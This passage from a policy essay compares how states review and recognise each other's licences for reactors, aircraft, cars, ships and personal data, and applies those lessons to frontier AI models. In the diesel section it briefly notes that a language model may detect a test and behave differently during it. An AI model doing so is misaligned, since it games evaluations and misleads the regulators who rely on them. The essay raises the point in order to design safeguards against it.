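Japan replaced NISA in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the environment ministry. According to NucNet, a nuclear news agency, the new regulator invited a larger review in January 2016, with five IAEA staff and 19 experts from 17 countries. The team advised Japan to improve the staff's skills and to change the law so that inspectors could work more effectively.

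Some of the 2016 team's advice was not new. Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who assisted the team, said that the 2007 mission had also raised the problem with inspections but that Japan had never acted (Associated Press, *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law*, 2016). Japan did act after the 2016 mission, and in January 2020 the leader of a follow-up team, Ramzi Jammal of Canada's nuclear regulator, said that it had made "considerable headway" (World Nuclear News, *IAEA notes strengthened safety inspections in Japan*).

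Japan took about 13 years to deal with a weakness that the first review team had found in six days. The reviewers had the same powers in 2016 as in 2007, so the difference in Japan's response must come mostly from changes within the country. By 2016 it had an independent regulator, and the public had good reason to watch that regulator after the meltdowns. One country can't show how often governments follow such advice, but Japan's experience suggests that peer review does more to help regulators that already want to be strict than to change those that don't.

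### The attempt to make safety targets binding

Soon after Fukushima, Russia and Switzerland proposed making IAEA safety standards and peer reviews compulsory. China, India and the United States rejected this as an intrusion on their sovereignty, according to Hibbs. In December 2013 Switzerland made a narrower proposal, to add a paragraph to Article 18 of the convention, which covers design and construction. New plants would have to be designed and built with the aim of preventing accidents and, if one happened, avoiding radioactive releases that cause long-term contamination of land outside the plant. States would also have to apply these aims to existing plants when deciding on safety improvements.

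Most of the resistance was about existing plants. Article 6 already requires states to make all "reasonably practicable" improvements to them, so a state can argue that a change costs too much. Hibbs reports that the United States and other countries with older reactors feared the amendment would force them to close plants they couldn't affordably bring up to modern standards. European governments had long required expensive upgrades and overwhelmingly supported the proposal.

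Hibbs writes that reactor manufacturers also urged their governments to make sure the new rules would not classify their own design as unsafe or favour a competitor's. The American firm Westinghouse had designed its AP1000 reactor to hold molten fuel inside the reactor vessel, while the French EPR and a Russian design used a separate "core catcher". AI developers would have similar reasons to lobby over international tests, especially if a test suited one company's method of controlling its models better than another's.

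The voting rules made the amendment difficult to pass. With 77 parties at the time, a two-thirds majority of all parties meant 52 votes, and the amendment would then have needed 58 ratifications to take effect. It would have bound only the states that ratified it, so the United States could have stayed out while other countries accepted stricter duties. But the parties agreed to proceed by consensus, partly to avoid two classes of membership, and this gave each of them a veto. Diplomats told Reuters that Russia, which had wanted compulsory standards in 2011, now opposed the amendment along with the United States (*U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*).

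On 9 February 2015 the parties instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety (full text in the IAEA's *Summary Report*, 2015). Its first principle sets much the same aims for new plants as the Swiss proposal. For existing plants, states should carry out regular safety assessments and make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements in good time. The principles guide the parties "as appropriate", and governments should describe in their national reports how they apply them.

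In ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, the Swiss regulator's director called the declaration a success for Switzerland and for nuclear safety worldwide. France's regulator considered it a setback because it added no legal obligations. The French view seems more accurate, since the parties had dropped the binding duty that Switzerland originally wanted. But the declaration did give reviewers more specific questions to ask, which the United States and Russia accepted.

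The European Union went further with binding law. Its 2009 nuclear safety directive required member states to assess their own regulatory systems and invite an international peer review at least once every ten years. Malta's rules include this duty, although the country has no nuclear power plant. A 2014 amendment added joint reviews of a specific technical subject at least every six years, starting in 2017. It also wrote safety aims close to the Swiss proposal into EU law, but they require only reasonably practicable improvements to existing plants.

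An EU government can't avoid criticism by never inviting foreign reviewers, because the European Commission can take it to court if it breaks the directive requiring these reviews. But the reviewers can't revoke a licence, so the national regulator makes the final decision on each plant.

### The 2026 review meeting

The parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety last met in Vienna from 13 to 24 April 2026. By then the convention had 98 parties, and 37 of them had nuclear power plants that were running, under construction or permanently shut down. According to the parties' *Summary Report* (2026), 11 parties didn't attend, 13 submitted no report, and another 11, including China, submitted theirs late. None of the 11 absent countries has a nuclear power plant, so the review still covered the states where it matters most. But the absent countries included some that could be harmed by an accident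 in another state and have no say over that state's reactors.

Governments took the written questions fairly seriously. The parties asked 5,481 and got answers to 5,246, or about 96%, on time. But 33 parties asked none. Most of those have no nuclear plants and may lack the experts to challenge a country that does. If every state could question American and Chinese AI licences, many would probably lack the experts to do it well.

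The parties split into seven groups to discuss the reports. The groups identified 164 "challenges" and made 57 suggestions, but also recorded 22 good practices and 207 areas of good performance. ENSI (2026), for example, reports that Switzerland received four areas of good performance and one challenge, keeping enough technical experts in the long term. Each group agreed its country reports by consensus, and a country belongs to the group that reviews it, so it can probably resist a finding it strongly dislikes. The parties also acknowledged that the groups had judged countries differently, despite checklists meant to make them more consistent.

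### What would be different for AI?

Peer review is most useful when a government would want to be strict if it understood the danger. A reactor accident usually does much of its damage at home, as Fukushima did, so reviewers can appeal to the government's own interests. The AI model in the earlier example is worth 10 to its home state and does 6 of its harm there. If foreign reviewers showed that the harm at home would be 12, the state would lose 2 by approving the model and should refuse. But if they found more harm only abroad, a selfish government would still gain 4 by approving it, and the only penalty peer review adds is embarrassment.

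Secrecy would limit what reviewers could find. Article 27 of the nuclear convention lets states protect commercial secrets and information about national security. This barely hinders a review of a regulator's staffing or legal powers. An AI mission could likewise ask whether the regulator has enough engineers, who can overrule its refusals and whether it has ever refused a licence, without seeing a model's internal workings. But the reviewers in Japan examined such matters and still judged NISA to be independent, so an AI mission, like a certification audit, would probably also need to see the evidence behind some licences.

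Choosing reviewers would also be harder for AI. Nuclear missions can draw on experienced regulators from dozens of countries, while few governments have staff who have examined a frontier model. If the United States and China reviewed each other, each might suspect the other of looking for secrets or using criticism to slow a rival down. If each invited only friendly countries, the reports might be too lenient.

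Political conflict has already entered the nuclear reviews. In April 2026 one party reported that it could only partly fulfil its safety duties because it had lost control of a nuclear installation in an armed conflict. The UK government said in its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) that Russia's presence at the Zaporizhzhia plant prevented Ukraine's authorities from regulating it effectively. Russia disputed such accounts, and at the same meeting its representative gave one of three presentations in a session on strengthening national regulators. The parties still reviewed each other's reports, which suggests that rivals can cooperate on technical questions. But they had been reviewing each other for more than 25 years, and they had far fewer military secrets to protect in a civil power plant than they would in a frontier AI laboratory.

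The timetable would need the biggest change. For the 2026 meeting, governments had to submit their reports by 1 September 2025, send questions by 15 December and answer them by 16 March, so the reports were more than seven months old when the groups discussed them. The next meeting is in April 2029. After the pandemic, the parties combined two meetings into one, which left a six-year gap between 2017 and 2023.

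A reactor usually runs for decades, so late advice may still make it safer. An AI developer can release several models between two review meetings, and if a model's files are public, users may keep copies even after the regulator admits that licensing it was a mistake. Peer reviewers could still assess an AI regulator's independence and staff every few years, because institutions change slowly. Reviews of its licence decisions would have to start within weeks, with a permanent team of reviewers and a fixed date for the government's public reply.

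## When should one state accept another state's licence?

Peer reviewers can criticise a lax licence, but they can't keep the product out of their own countries. A host state can refuse the product unless it has promised to accept whatever the home state approves. Governments have given up part of this freedom for aircraft, cars and ships because examining every foreign product again would be slow and expensive. They have done so in three main ways.

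- Under *automatic recognition*, the host state treats the foreign licence as valid and doesn't examine the product.
- Under *conditional recognition*, it does the same, but only if the home state's requirements are at least equal to an agreed standard.
- Under *validation*, it issues its own approval, relying on the home regulator for most of the work and re-examining the points it chooses.

Suppose 20 states want to admit the same AI model and a full examination costs 100. If each state does its own, they spend 2,000 in total. Automatic recognition cuts the total to 100. If each of the 19 host states repeats a tenth of the work, validation costs 290 in total, which still saves most of the money. Validation also adds little delay if the host states do their checks while the home regulator is still doing its own.

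Under automatic recognition, a developer needs only one licence and will look for the easiest place to get it. A small country could earn fees and attract jobs by approving quickly, while other countries would suffer almost all the harm from a bad approval. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, describes this as a "race to the bottom" in which developers move to the places with the weakest safety standards. Conditional recognition rules out countries with weak laws, but a country can have good laws and apply them badly, as ICAO's audits show. Validation gives the host state a chance to notice when this has happened.

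### How American and European regulators check each other's aircraft

Aviation uses more than one of these methods. Article 33 of the 1944 Chicago Convention requires states to recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and crew licences if the requirements behind them are "equal or above the minimum standards" set under the convention (as quoted by South Africa in ICAO's *Enhancing Regulatory Capacity Through Recognition of Equivalence*). This conditional recognition covers individual aircraft and crew members, but it doesn't oblige a state to approve a new aircraft design just because the manufacturer's home regulator has.

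The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) rely on a bilateral agreement for design approvals. The current procedures took effect on 10 June 2025, according to the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement*. An earlier version of the procedures, EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures*, describes three options. Under acceptance, the second authority relies on the first one's approval and issues none of its own. Under streamlined validation, it issues an approval without a technical review. Under technical validation, its engineers examine parts of the design.

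EASA's *Large Aeroplanes Safety Emphasis Items list* (2025) shows American manufacturers in advance which subjects EASA may review again. In December 2025, for example, EASA added the use of multicore processors, and it plans further updates as it learns from new projects and from aircraft in service. The FAA's *Safety Emphasis Item (SEI) List* does the same for European aircraft and includes some of the points on which the two sides' standards differ significantly. AI regulators could publish similar lists so that developers would know what to expect and host states wouldn't have to repeat every check.

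Regulators who trust each other tend to check each other's work less over time. In September 2017, the two authorities signed a revision that allowed "increased acceptance of approvals without technical involvement" by the second authority (Aviation Today, 2017). According to the trade magazine ISHN, the aim was to make the best use of each authority's expertise. Thirteen months later, a new Boeing aircraft that both authorities had approved crashed into the Java Sea.

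### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

American law lets the FAA delegate design checks to a manufacturer's own employees, and Boeing employees did much of this work on the MAX. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, and key FAA officials didn't fully understand the change. In October 2019, experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's certification work on it independently. They also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA. In a January 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two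 of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

EASA had missed the problem when it validated the MAX in March 2017, too early for the looser procedures of September 2017 to be the cause. A likely reason is that a second authority chooses what to examine partly from the manufacturer's description of the design. Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic", so the system would not have stood out. An AI regulator that picked its tests from the developer's list of risks could make the same mistake.

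After the second crash, host states acted before the home state. China and Indonesia grounded the aircraft on 11 March. Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom and EASA followed on 12 March, while the FAA still said it had no basis for a grounding. Canada and then the United States acted on 13 March, citing new satellite data on the Ethiopian flight. None of the earlier regulators had proved the design was at fault, but two similar crashes of a new aircraft gave them good reason to ground it while investigators looked for the cause.

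The European agency, EASA, then refused to rely on the FAA's review of the repairs. It examined the whole flight-control system as well as MCAS, and its pilots flew their own tests in September 2020. The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020, and EASA did so on 27 January 2021. EASA also let pilots silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, which the FAA did not allow, and temporarily banned some precision landing approaches.

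European engineers now examine critical parts of new Boeing aircraft, such as flight controls, more closely than they did before the 737 MAX accidents, according to the aviation training firm Sassofia (2026). But EASA's freedom to ground the aircraft protected European passengers in 2019 better than its earlier right to examine the design. This suggests that an AI agreement should protect the right to suspend recognition of a licence, even if it limits the checks host states may make beforehand.

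A host state can also abuse its power to reject another state's licence. Chinese airlines did not resume commercial Boeing 737 MAX flights until January 2023, more than two years after American ones. China was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing a competing airliner, so outsiders found it hard to tell how much of the delay was about safety.

### Diesel cars and the choice of regulator

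The European Union goes further with cars. Under EU type approval, a manufacturer submits a new model to the authority of any member state, and that authority's approval allows the model to be sold throughout the EU. Manufacturers also choose and pay the laboratories that run the tests. Before the rules changed, only the authority that had granted an approval could withdraw it, so the other member states had little power to correct a bad one.

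In 2007 EU law banned defeat devices, which weaken a car's emission controls outside the test. But Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised the official laboratory test and turned the controls up during it. A team at West Virginia University in the United States exposed this by driving a Volkswagen Jetta on ordinary roads and measuring nitrogen oxides at 15 to 35 times the American limit. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of cheating, and Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

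By 2011 the European Commission's own scientists had published measurements showing that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. This was a warning to European authorities, though not proof of cheating, since the laboratory test was also unrealistically gentle. Yet no national authority looked for defeat devices, and a European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that member states had failed to enforce the ban on them.

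Some states were slow to act even after the Volkswagen emissions scandal. In December 2016 the European Commission opened legal proceedings against Germany, Luxembourg, Spain and the United Kingdom for not penalising Volkswagen. Germany complained that Fiat Chrysler cars switched off their emission controls, but Italy, which had approved the cars, defended the company. Germany could test a Fiat and find a problem, but it needed Italy to withdraw the approval. Both countries were home to large carmakers and had something to lose from strict enforcement.

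EU Regulation 2018/858, which took effect in September 2020, kept the rule that one member state's approval of a vehicle is valid across the EU, but added checks that don't depend on the approving authority. Each member state must test cars already on the market, with at least one test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered there in the previous year. A country with 3 million registrations must run at least 75 tests. The Commission can run its own tests, order recalls across the EU and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle. It also periodically reviews the work of national approval authorities.

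The diesel case may be the closest of these examples to AI, because the cars met emissions limits only when their software detected a test. A language model may also detect a test and behave differently during it. Volkswagen's method worked because the official test was public and always the same. Host states could make such evasion harder by keeping some tests secret and by checking models in ordinary use after release.

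### What port inspectors add

Shipping shows how host states can check licences from countries with little reason to be strict. A shipowner can register a vessel in a country such as Panama or Liberia, even with no other connection to that country. The country earns registration fees and is responsible for the ship's safety certificates. Critics call such registrations flags of convenience.

Governments may inspect foreign ships that visit their ports, since an oil spill or a fire would harm those ports. Inspectors usually start with the certificates and look more closely if something seems wrong. They can detain a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it. European countries and Canada coordinate this work under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding of 1982. They publish white, grey and black lists of flags based on how often inspectors detain their ships, and they generally inspect ships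 with badly rated flags more often.

A poor rating delays shipowners, which gives registries a reason to improve. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, two of the largest open registries, have been on the white list for years. So a country that earns money from licences won't necessarily be lax if a poor reputation would hurt its customers. AI regulators could copy this by testing more of the models from home states whose earlier approvals turned out badly. But a host state can't detain a downloadable model the way a port can detain a ship.

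### What evidence could AI regulators share?

A host state needs to know what the home regulator tested before it can sensibly recognise a licence. Thurnherr sorts the information held by the British and American AI institutes by whether a leak would expose company secrets, help a rival or make misuse easier. She would share evaluation standards, testing software and definitions of an AI incident by default. She would decide case by case on detailed test methods and on results shared after release. She thinks results shared before release, access to unreleased models, and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) should go to trusted allies at most.

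This creates a problem for mutual recognition, because a host state needs the test results before release to decide whether to admit a model on the first day. Developers could lose trust in the home regulator if it shares those results with dozens of governments. Mutual recognition is therefore more likely among small groups of allies than worldwide. Regulators could give wider groups a summary of which tests a model passed, without describing how to bring out its dangerous abilities. The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptographic and hardware methods for protecting secrets during outside tests, which might eventually let more countries take part.

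Some governments have started work that could make it easier to accept each other's licences. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to work on compatible standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices", according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). They will send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. The agreement covers security practices, and neither country has yet promised to accept the other's approval of a model.

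On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a broader text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). It commits them to publishing the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and creating a public repository. That would make regulators' work easier to compare, but the signatories still have to agree on the format. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, reported that testers at an earlier meeting in San Diego disagreed about how flexible report templates should be. BetaKit reported in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the declaration.

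States also need to agree on how much risk is acceptable before they recognise each other's licences. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) recommends that like-minded states set safety thresholds together, and that work involving both the United States and China start with incident response plans. Comparing these plans would be useful, but it wouldn't give either country much reason to accept the other's licences.

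### Joint testing by national institutes

The closest existing practice to validation is the work of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are institutes or offices from the EU and nine countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom but not China. They test models together to improve their methods, but they don't approve or refuse anything.

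UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third joint test, whose results appeared in July 2025. The test examined AI agents, and the United States was not among the listed participants. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, with about 1,500 tasks. Two other AI models graded the agents' behaviour, and people then checked the grades. One model disagreed with the human graders about 23% of the time and the other about 28%, and in most languages the models were more lenient. A home regulator that used automatic grading and a host state that used human graders could therefore reach different verdicts on identical behaviour.

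For the cybersecurity part, British, Australian and EU testers ran the same two sets of tasks on two open-source models, starting with the same settings and then varying them. When the testers made the models' answers more random, one model became less accurate, while the other barely changed. The testers also found that the models had run into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. A host state that overlooked such faults could conclude that a model was less dangerous than it was.

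In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published their first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It recommends that evaluators always use the same scoring rules when comparing models, though they may need different prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. The guidance doesn't cover agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, how likely a model is to misbehave, or how to interpret results. A decision about a frontier licence would depend heavily on all of these. The members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

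### Which tests should a host state be able to repeat?

A host state should at least be able to repeat the tests the home regulator relied on for its approval, using the same model version, settings and scoring rules. It also needs to be able to run its own tests, for instance to check whether the safeguards work in its languages or whether the model could help someone attack its hospitals or power grid. Testers can do much of this with ordinary access to the model, without seeing its weights. They would need special access from the developer to measure what the model could do without its safeguards.

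Host states would learn more by dividing these tests among themselves. If each of 19 host states had an independent 10% chance of finding a fault that the home regulator missed, the chance that at least one found it would be 1 − 0.9¹⁹, or about 86%. If they all ran the same test with the same blind spot, that chance could stay near 10%. Thurnherr similarly warns that too much sharing could produce a research "monoculture". A few common tests would make results comparable, and each state could keep a few others to itself so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them.

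All of this depends on access to the models, which the home state may be able to cut off. In May 2026, Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let the American and British institutes test their models before release (IT Pro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*). But in September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until an American review was complete. Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

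The White House had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Later that month the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he acknowledged that a country relying on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Britain's access rests on voluntary agreements with the developers. A recognition treaty could make access a condition of recognition, so that a foreign licence would have no effect in Britain until British testers had seen the model.

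### When may a host state suspend recognition?

The earlier cases suggest at least four good grounds for suspension.

- The model, or a close relative of it, causes a serious incident that the home regulator can't yet explain.
- The host state repeats an agreed test and gets a clearly worse result, after ruling out differences in method.
- The developer changes the model substantially after the home regulator tested it, as Boeing did with MCAS.
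- The home regulator withholds evidence or loses its independence.

Loss of independence may be the hardest of these to judge. In November 2026 the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the American government's testing centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. This doesn't prove its tests are wrong, and some observers think closer ties to the president could bring it more money and influence. But a host state that can't read the results would have good reason to run its own tests before accepting an American licence.

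A serious incident calls for immediate action, as in March 2019. To discourage protectionism, an agreement could require the host state to publish its reasons for a suspension within days and apply the same rule to its own companies. The suspension could end after a fixed period unless an independent panel found evidence to support it. Companies would still lose some sales to mistaken suspensions, but that seems acceptable if the panel works quickly, because a few weeks of lost sales are easier to recover from than a large cyberattack.

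### Harm before release

Recognising release licences can't protect a host state from what a model does during training or testing, as in the Medicare case. But the host state could refuse to recognise a release licence unless the home state had also licensed the training run and inspected the developer's security. The companies that signed the Paris Declaration have promised to be able to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, and a recognition agreement could make that a requirement. The threat of losing foreign customers might then make a developer more careful from the start. That threat would have little effect on a company that kept its most capable model for its own research, or on a government that trained one for its armed forces, because neither would need a foreign market. The host state might not learn that such a model existed until it had caused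 harm.

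## What happens when one home regulator decides for everyone?

A host state that suspends its recognition of a foreign licence acts after the home regulator has decided. When several states share a lead regulator, the other states' regulators can object while its decision is still a draft, but the final version binds them all. The European Union has enforced its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), this way since May 2018. The GDPR lets companies use personal data without a licence, and regulators investigate them afterwards. But it has put one small country in charge of supervising many of the world's largest technology companies for the whole EU, so it is good evidence of how a lead regulator uses that power and how well the others can correct it.

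### How Ireland came to lead

Under Article 56 of the GDPR, the lead regulator in a cross-border case is the one in the country where the company has its "main establishment" in the EU. This is usually its European head office, unless another European office decides how and why the company uses personal data. The company then deals mainly with that one regulator, an arrangement called the one-stop-shop. Regulators in other affected countries, called "concerned authorities", take complaints from their own residents and comment on the lead regulator's work, according to the *Article 65 FAQ* (2020) from the European Data Protection Board, where the national regulators meet.

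Meta, Google, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have their European head offices in Ireland, which attracted them with low corporate taxes, an English-speaking workforce and access to the EU market. They aren't Irish national champions in the usual sense, since none of them began there, but Ireland depends on such companies. In recent years, ten corporate groups have paid more than half of its corporation tax. Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission (DPC), is legally independent of the government.

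### The WhatsApp case, step by step

1. In December 2018 the DPC opened an inquiry into whether WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta, told people clearly enough what it did with their data.
2. In December 2020 it sent a draft decision to the other regulators, as Article 60 requires. They had four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection", which must show that the draft poses a significant risk to people's rights or to the free flow of data. A regulator that stays silent counts as agreeing.
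3. Eight regulators objected. The DPC had proposed a fine of €30–50 million, which they considered too low for such a serious case affecting so many people (BIIA's *Ireland fines WhatsApp 225 million euros after EDPB intervenes*).
4. The regulators couldn't agree, so the DPC referred the dispute to the Board under Article 65. The Board needs a two-thirds majority. If it can't reach one within two months, a simple majority is enough in the following two weeks.
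5. On 28 July 2021 the Board found additional violations and gave the DPC "a clear instruction" to reassess and increase the fine, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd*.
6. The DPC had one month to issue the final decision. In September it fined WhatsApp €225 million.

The final fine was between 4.5 and 7.5 times what Ireland had proposed. BNN Bloomberg's *WhatsApp in line for fine as data watchdogs resolve dispute* reported that WhatsApp had already set aside €77.5 million, apparently for possible fines. If the money was for that purpose, the company expected a larger fine than its own regulator had proposed.

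The Board did its part fairly quickly. The whole case took about 33 months, and the other regulators waited 24 months for a draft that they could object to.

### What the other regulators changed

The Board's next major intervention concerned the legal basis for personalised advertising as well as the size of a fine. In 2018, people in Belgium, Germany and Austria complained about how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used their data. The Irish regulator's draft decisions accepted Meta's argument that it could process data for personalised advertising because this was part of its contract with users. In December 2022 the Board rejected that argument and told the regulator to change them, as the Maltese law firm GVZH explains. The regulator then fined Meta €390 million over Facebook and Instagram. If nobody had objected, one regulator's reading of the law would have allowed the practice throughout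 the EU.

In 2023 the dispute was about whether to fine Meta at all. Ireland had found that Meta was illegally transferring Europeans' data to the United States, and proposed ordering the company to stop. Ireland argued that anything more would go beyond what was "appropriate, proportionate and necessary" (Compliance Chief 360's *Meta Fined a Record $1.3 Billion for EU Data Protection Violations*). All 47 concerned authorities, including Germany's many regional regulators, agreed that Meta had broken the law and should suspend the transfers, but four of them also wanted a fine, according to a DPC statement reposted in PogoWasRight's *Meta fined record $1.3 billion for violating EU privacy rules*. On 13 April 2023 the Board agreed with the four, and the fine came to €1.2 billion, then the largest under the GDPR (EDPB's *1.2 billion euro fine for Facebook* (2023)).

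The Irish draft did not let Meta off, since its order to stop sending data to America could have cost the company more than the fine. The case shows that an objection needs little support at first. Four of the 47 regulators were enough to bring the dispute to the Board, where they then needed a majority.

Ireland has since issued large fines without the Board's involvement. The other regulators raised no objections to the LinkedIn and TikTok draft decisions in this table.

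| Case | Inquiry opened | Final decision | Months | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, unclear information | December 2018 | September 2021 | 33 | €225 million |
| Meta, transfers to the US | August 2020 | May 2023 | 33 | €1.2 billion |
| LinkedIn, targeted advertising | August 2018 | October 2024 | 74 | €310 million |
| TikTok, transfers to China | September 2021 | May 2025 | 44 | €530 million |

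Ireland may have become stricter because it had learned what other regulators would accept. That would be a benefit of having them review its drafts, and it wouldn't appear in a count of disputes. But Ireland's cases didn't get faster. The LinkedIn inquiry took more than six years, although nobody disputed the result.

### Is the Irish regulator too lenient?

Ireland's defenders first cite the law, which gives companies a right to see the case against them and reply to it. A regulator that skips these steps may lose in court. In 2020 Facebook persuaded the Irish High Court to pause the inquiry into its transfers of data to the United States while the court heard its complaints about the procedure. Facebook lost in May 2021, but by then the inquiry had been paused for months. Ireland also had an unusually heavy workload, with at least 28 open inquiries into technology companies in 2021, ten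 of them into Facebook.

They can also point to results. By May 2025 the DPC had issued more than €4 billion in fines, the most of any EU regulator. The Board says that regulators agree in "the vast majority of cases" (EDPB's *Cooperation between authorities*). The DPC can also act quickly when it wants to. In June 2024 Meta paused a plan to train AI models on Europeans' public posts after the DPC asked it to. That August the DPC took the social network X to court over the training of its Grok model, and within days X agreed to stop using some of the data.

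Critics answer that much of the €4 billion came from the other regulators. The Board added the whole €1.2 billion in the data transfer case and at least €175 million in the 2021 WhatsApp case, together about a third of the total. Between 2020 and 2023 the Board issued nine binding decisions on objections to draft decisions, eight of which concerned Irish drafts. Ireland handled many of the biggest cases, so it would have had more disputes than most countries anyway. But in the largest cases the Board asked it to be stricter. If Ireland had been making random mistakes, it would sometimes have been too harsh.

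The other main criticism is delay. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. The DPC reported that by the end of that year it had concluded 65% of the cross-border complaints for which it was the lead regulator. The two figures are compatible, because most complaints are much smaller than the cases the campaigners counted, and a regulator can often settle them without a formal decision. The campaigners' figure is more relevant to frontier AI, since a licensing system would deal mostly with a few large and difficult cases, but it is out of date, as Ireland has decided many of its biggest cases since 2021.

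The critics seem to have the better argument about Ireland's early drafts, but Ireland has the better argument about its recent ones. Neither side can show how many investigations Ireland should have opened but didn't, because those cases produced no drafts to count.

### Can the others order an investigation?

In the 2022 Meta cases, the Board also told Ireland to investigate uses of data that its drafts hadn't examined, and to write new draft decisions about them. Ireland challenged this in court, arguing that the Board's power to correct a draft didn't extend to matters the lead regulator had left out.

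The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, rejected this in *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board* (January 2025). It held that an objection may concern a gap in the analysis, because nobody can tell whether a company broke the law in an area nobody examined. Ireland also argued that reopening inquiries would defeat the purpose of the one-stop-shop, which was meant to save companies trouble. The court replied that simpler procedures can't take priority over people's right to data protection, and that a lead regulator can avoid the problem by investigating everything relevant from the start. It also found no threat to Ireland's independence, since the Board's members are independent regulators too.

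An AI licensing system would need a similar power, so that reviewers could demand tests that a home regulator had left out of the file.

The judgment still left a gap, because other regulators can object to the scope of an investigation but not to how the lead regulator conducts it. When the Board orders further work, the lead has to put that work ahead of its other tasks only in urgent cases. So even after losing the case, Ireland could still decide when to start the further work. The judgment came nearly seven years after the original complaints.

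Companies have been challenging the Board too. WhatsApp contested the Board's 2021 decision, but the General Court dismissed the case in 2022 without considering whether the decision was right, saying that WhatsApp should challenge the Irish regulator in a national court. On 10 February 2026 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, overturned that ruling in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026). The judges found that WhatsApp could challenge the Board's decision directly because it had bound the Irish regulator completely. More than seven years after the inquiry began, they sent the case back to the General Court to decide whether WhatsApp had broken the law.

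WhatsApp welcomed the ruling and called the Board an "unelected authority" that should answer to the courts (The Irish Times' *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026)). It has a point, because a company shouldn't have to sue a national regulator over a decision that the regulator had no power to change. If an international body could order a home state to refuse a licence, the developer would need a court or tribunal where it could challenge that body. A good design would also specify in advance whether the refusal stays in force during the appeal.

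### New deadlines from 2027

The EU has tried to deal with the delays with a new law, the European Parliament and Council's *additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025). Regulation 2016/679 is the GDPR. The new law sets these time limits for ordinary cases that begin with a complaint.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The regulator that received the complaint passes it to the presumed lead | 6 weeks |
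| The lead confirms that it is in charge, or asks the Board to settle who is | 6 weeks |
| The lead sends the others a summary of the main issues | 3 months after confirming |
| The lead sends them a draft decision | 15 months after confirming, plus up to 12 more in complex cases |
| If others object, the lead revises the draft or refers the case to the Board | 3 months |

The summary may be more useful than the deadlines. It must set out what the lead intends to investigate and, where possible, what penalties it is considering. The other regulators then have four weeks to comment. If they can't agree with the lead on the scope of a complaint case, the lead must ask the Board for an urgent binding decision. Under these rules, the Board would probably have settled the scope of the Meta inquiries within months of the 2018 complaints.

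The deadlines are generous. Including the first two steps, a complex case can take almost 30 months to reach a draft. The WhatsApp draft took 24 months, so Ireland could have met the new limit without working faster. Missing a deadline also doesn't invalidate the lead's later decision. That is sensible, because otherwise a guilty company could escape whenever its regulator was late, but something else then has to pressure the lead to act on time.

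The new law supplies some of that pressure. If the lead extends its deadline, another regulator can warn it that people's rights need protection. If the lead then misses the extended deadline, that regulator may take temporary measures in its own country without proving that the matter is urgent. Judges must also consider missed deadlines when someone sues a regulator for failing to handle a complaint. The Board will publish each year the average length of cases.

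The law has been in force since January 2026 but will apply only from 2 April 2027, according to Arthur Cox's *Cross-border processing complaints* (2025). The new deadlines won't cover investigations already under way. If someone complained on the first day and the lead regulator used all the time available, the draft would arrive in September 2029.

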